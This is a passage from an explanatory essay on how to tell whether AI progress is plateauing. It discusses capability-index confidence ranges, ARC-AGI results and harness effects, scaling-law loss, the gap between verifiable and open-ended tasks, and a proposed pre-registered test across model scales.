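| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 |

The ranges for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 don't overlap, so the improvement over those five months is fairly clear. The ranges for the two Claude models overlap almost completely. All three ranges extend much further up than down. For GPT-5.4 the upper margin is 7.6 units and the lower one 2.5, probably because the available tests contain too few tasks that it fails, which is another form of ceiling effect. A later model could be several units better than GPT-5.4 and their ranges could still overlap, and several successive models would have to show no gain before the index could show a plateau.

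The index also summarises each model in one number, which works only if abilities rise together. ARC Prize's results may include an exception. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. A difference in harness could explain a gap that large, and ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness. If both models used the same harness, no single number could describe both well. In that case, an average can keep rising because one ability is improving while another has stopped.

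Text-prediction loss is the most direct measure of pretraining. It is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text it had not seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted loss with a formula of this form:

```
loss = E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (training tokens)^β
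```

*E* is the part that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and data. To see what normal progress looks like, let *E* be 1.70 and suppose that each tenfold increase in both parameters and data halves the rest:

| Scale | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.94 | |
| 10× | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 100× | 1.76 | 0.06 |
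| 1,000× | 1.73 | 0.03 |

Each step takes more compute than the last and improves the loss by half as much, just as the scaling formula predicts, so shrinking gains alone aren't a plateau. A plateau in pretraining would mean that a new model's loss was clearly above the curve fitted to smaller models.

Loss has no floor effect, so it can show a change long before a benchmark does. But a lower loss doesn't translate directly into useful skills. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, and a tiny improvement in the average could come from the few that require understanding. Base models' loss could follow its scaling curve perfectly while their scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low. Outsiders also can't compare loss between companies' models, because it depends on the text and on how each model splits it into tokens.

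The three measures could give conflicting results about whether progress is slowing, because each has its own unit and no fact about intelligence determines how many index points equal a doubling of task length. A claim that ability has nearly stopped growing would hold in any of these units, but a claim that growth has halved holds only in the unit chosen.

### Work that is hard to score

All of these measures depend on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks on which reasoning models improve most easily. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the necessary data and checks first in areas where they will earn the money back.

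The tasks in benchmarks are not a random sample of what people want AI to do. An automatic check makes a task suitable for both benchmarks and training. Benchmark scores could therefore keep rising while models stopped getting better at work that has no automatic check, such as choosing a research question or advising on a difficult decision. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

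Such a gap isn't necessarily a plateau, because models may be improving at both kinds of work, but faster at one. Skills can also carry over from one to the other, as planning and memory do when a model moves from games to research. The recent proofs in mathematics are impressive evidence of ability but weak evidence on this point, because proofs are among the easiest things to check.

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, but it still doesn't fill the gap, because its designers set each game's goal in advance and the software detects when a player reaches it.

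Researchers can score open-ended work by having experts compare results from an older and a newer model without knowing which is which. If the newer model's work is better 55% of the time, experts with perfect judgement would need about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If they pick the better work only 75% of the time, the newer model wins 52.5% of the comparisons, and they would need about 3,100. A benchmark with 120 puzzles can detect a similar change in ability with far less work if the puzzles are at the right difficulty. A slowdown in progress on open-ended work would therefore be hard to detect even if people were looking for it.

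### A test that could detect one

A company could test for a plateau in pretraining with a family of models that differ only in scale. Suppose it trains four, each with ten times the computing power of the one before and with the same methods. The tasks are new and come in four groups of increasing difficulty, with 200 in each. The company tests the three smaller models first, finds that ability rises by 2 units per step, and calculates what the fourth should score if that continues. The table compares this prediction with what would happen if ability rose by only half a unit:

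| Tasks | Third model | Fourth model, steady progress | Fourth model, plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Medium | 73% | 95% | 82% |
| Hard | 27% | 73% | 38% |
| Very hard | 5% | 27% | 8% |

With 200 tasks in a group, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points. Scores on the hard tasks differ by 35 points between the two outcomes, while scores on the easy tasks are too close to distinguish them. The benchmark includes a wide range of difficulty because nobody knows beforehand which tasks will be the right difficulty for the fourth model.

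Testers have to use the same harness for every model and rerun the old models if it changes. ARC Prize declined to spend $40,000 on reruns in June. In September, its twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,000 at the prices it published. It would also help to use two harnesses throughout, one that preserves a model's reasoning and one that doesn't, since a slowdown with only one of them would suggest that memory was the cause.

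A larger model costs more per token, so a fixed dollar budget gives it fewer tokens to reason with, while a fixed token budget makes it more expensive to run. Testing every model at several budgets avoids having to choose between the two. If the largest model does no better than the next largest at any budget, scaling up pretraining has stopped helping. If each model's score stops rising as its budget grows, and larger models still score higher, then more test-time compute has stopped helping while scaling up pretraining still does.

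The company should publish its prediction before it tests the largest model, including the harness, the budgets and the range of scores that would count as a plateau. A remark from July 2026 shows why these details matter. Alberto noted that extending the trend line would have ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year. Models were scoring above 99% by then with the Provider Adapter, but the best score with the Standard harness was 81.2%. Because the forecast didn't specify a harness, it could be judged either right or too optimistic.

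Outsiders can run a smaller version of this test on open-weight models if a developer releases several sizes and describes how it trained them. But the largest models matter most for the claim, and only the companies that own them can vary their size. Even for those companies, one low result could come from a training run that went wrong. They would need to see the shortfall again in a second run, or in the next size up, before calling it a plateau.
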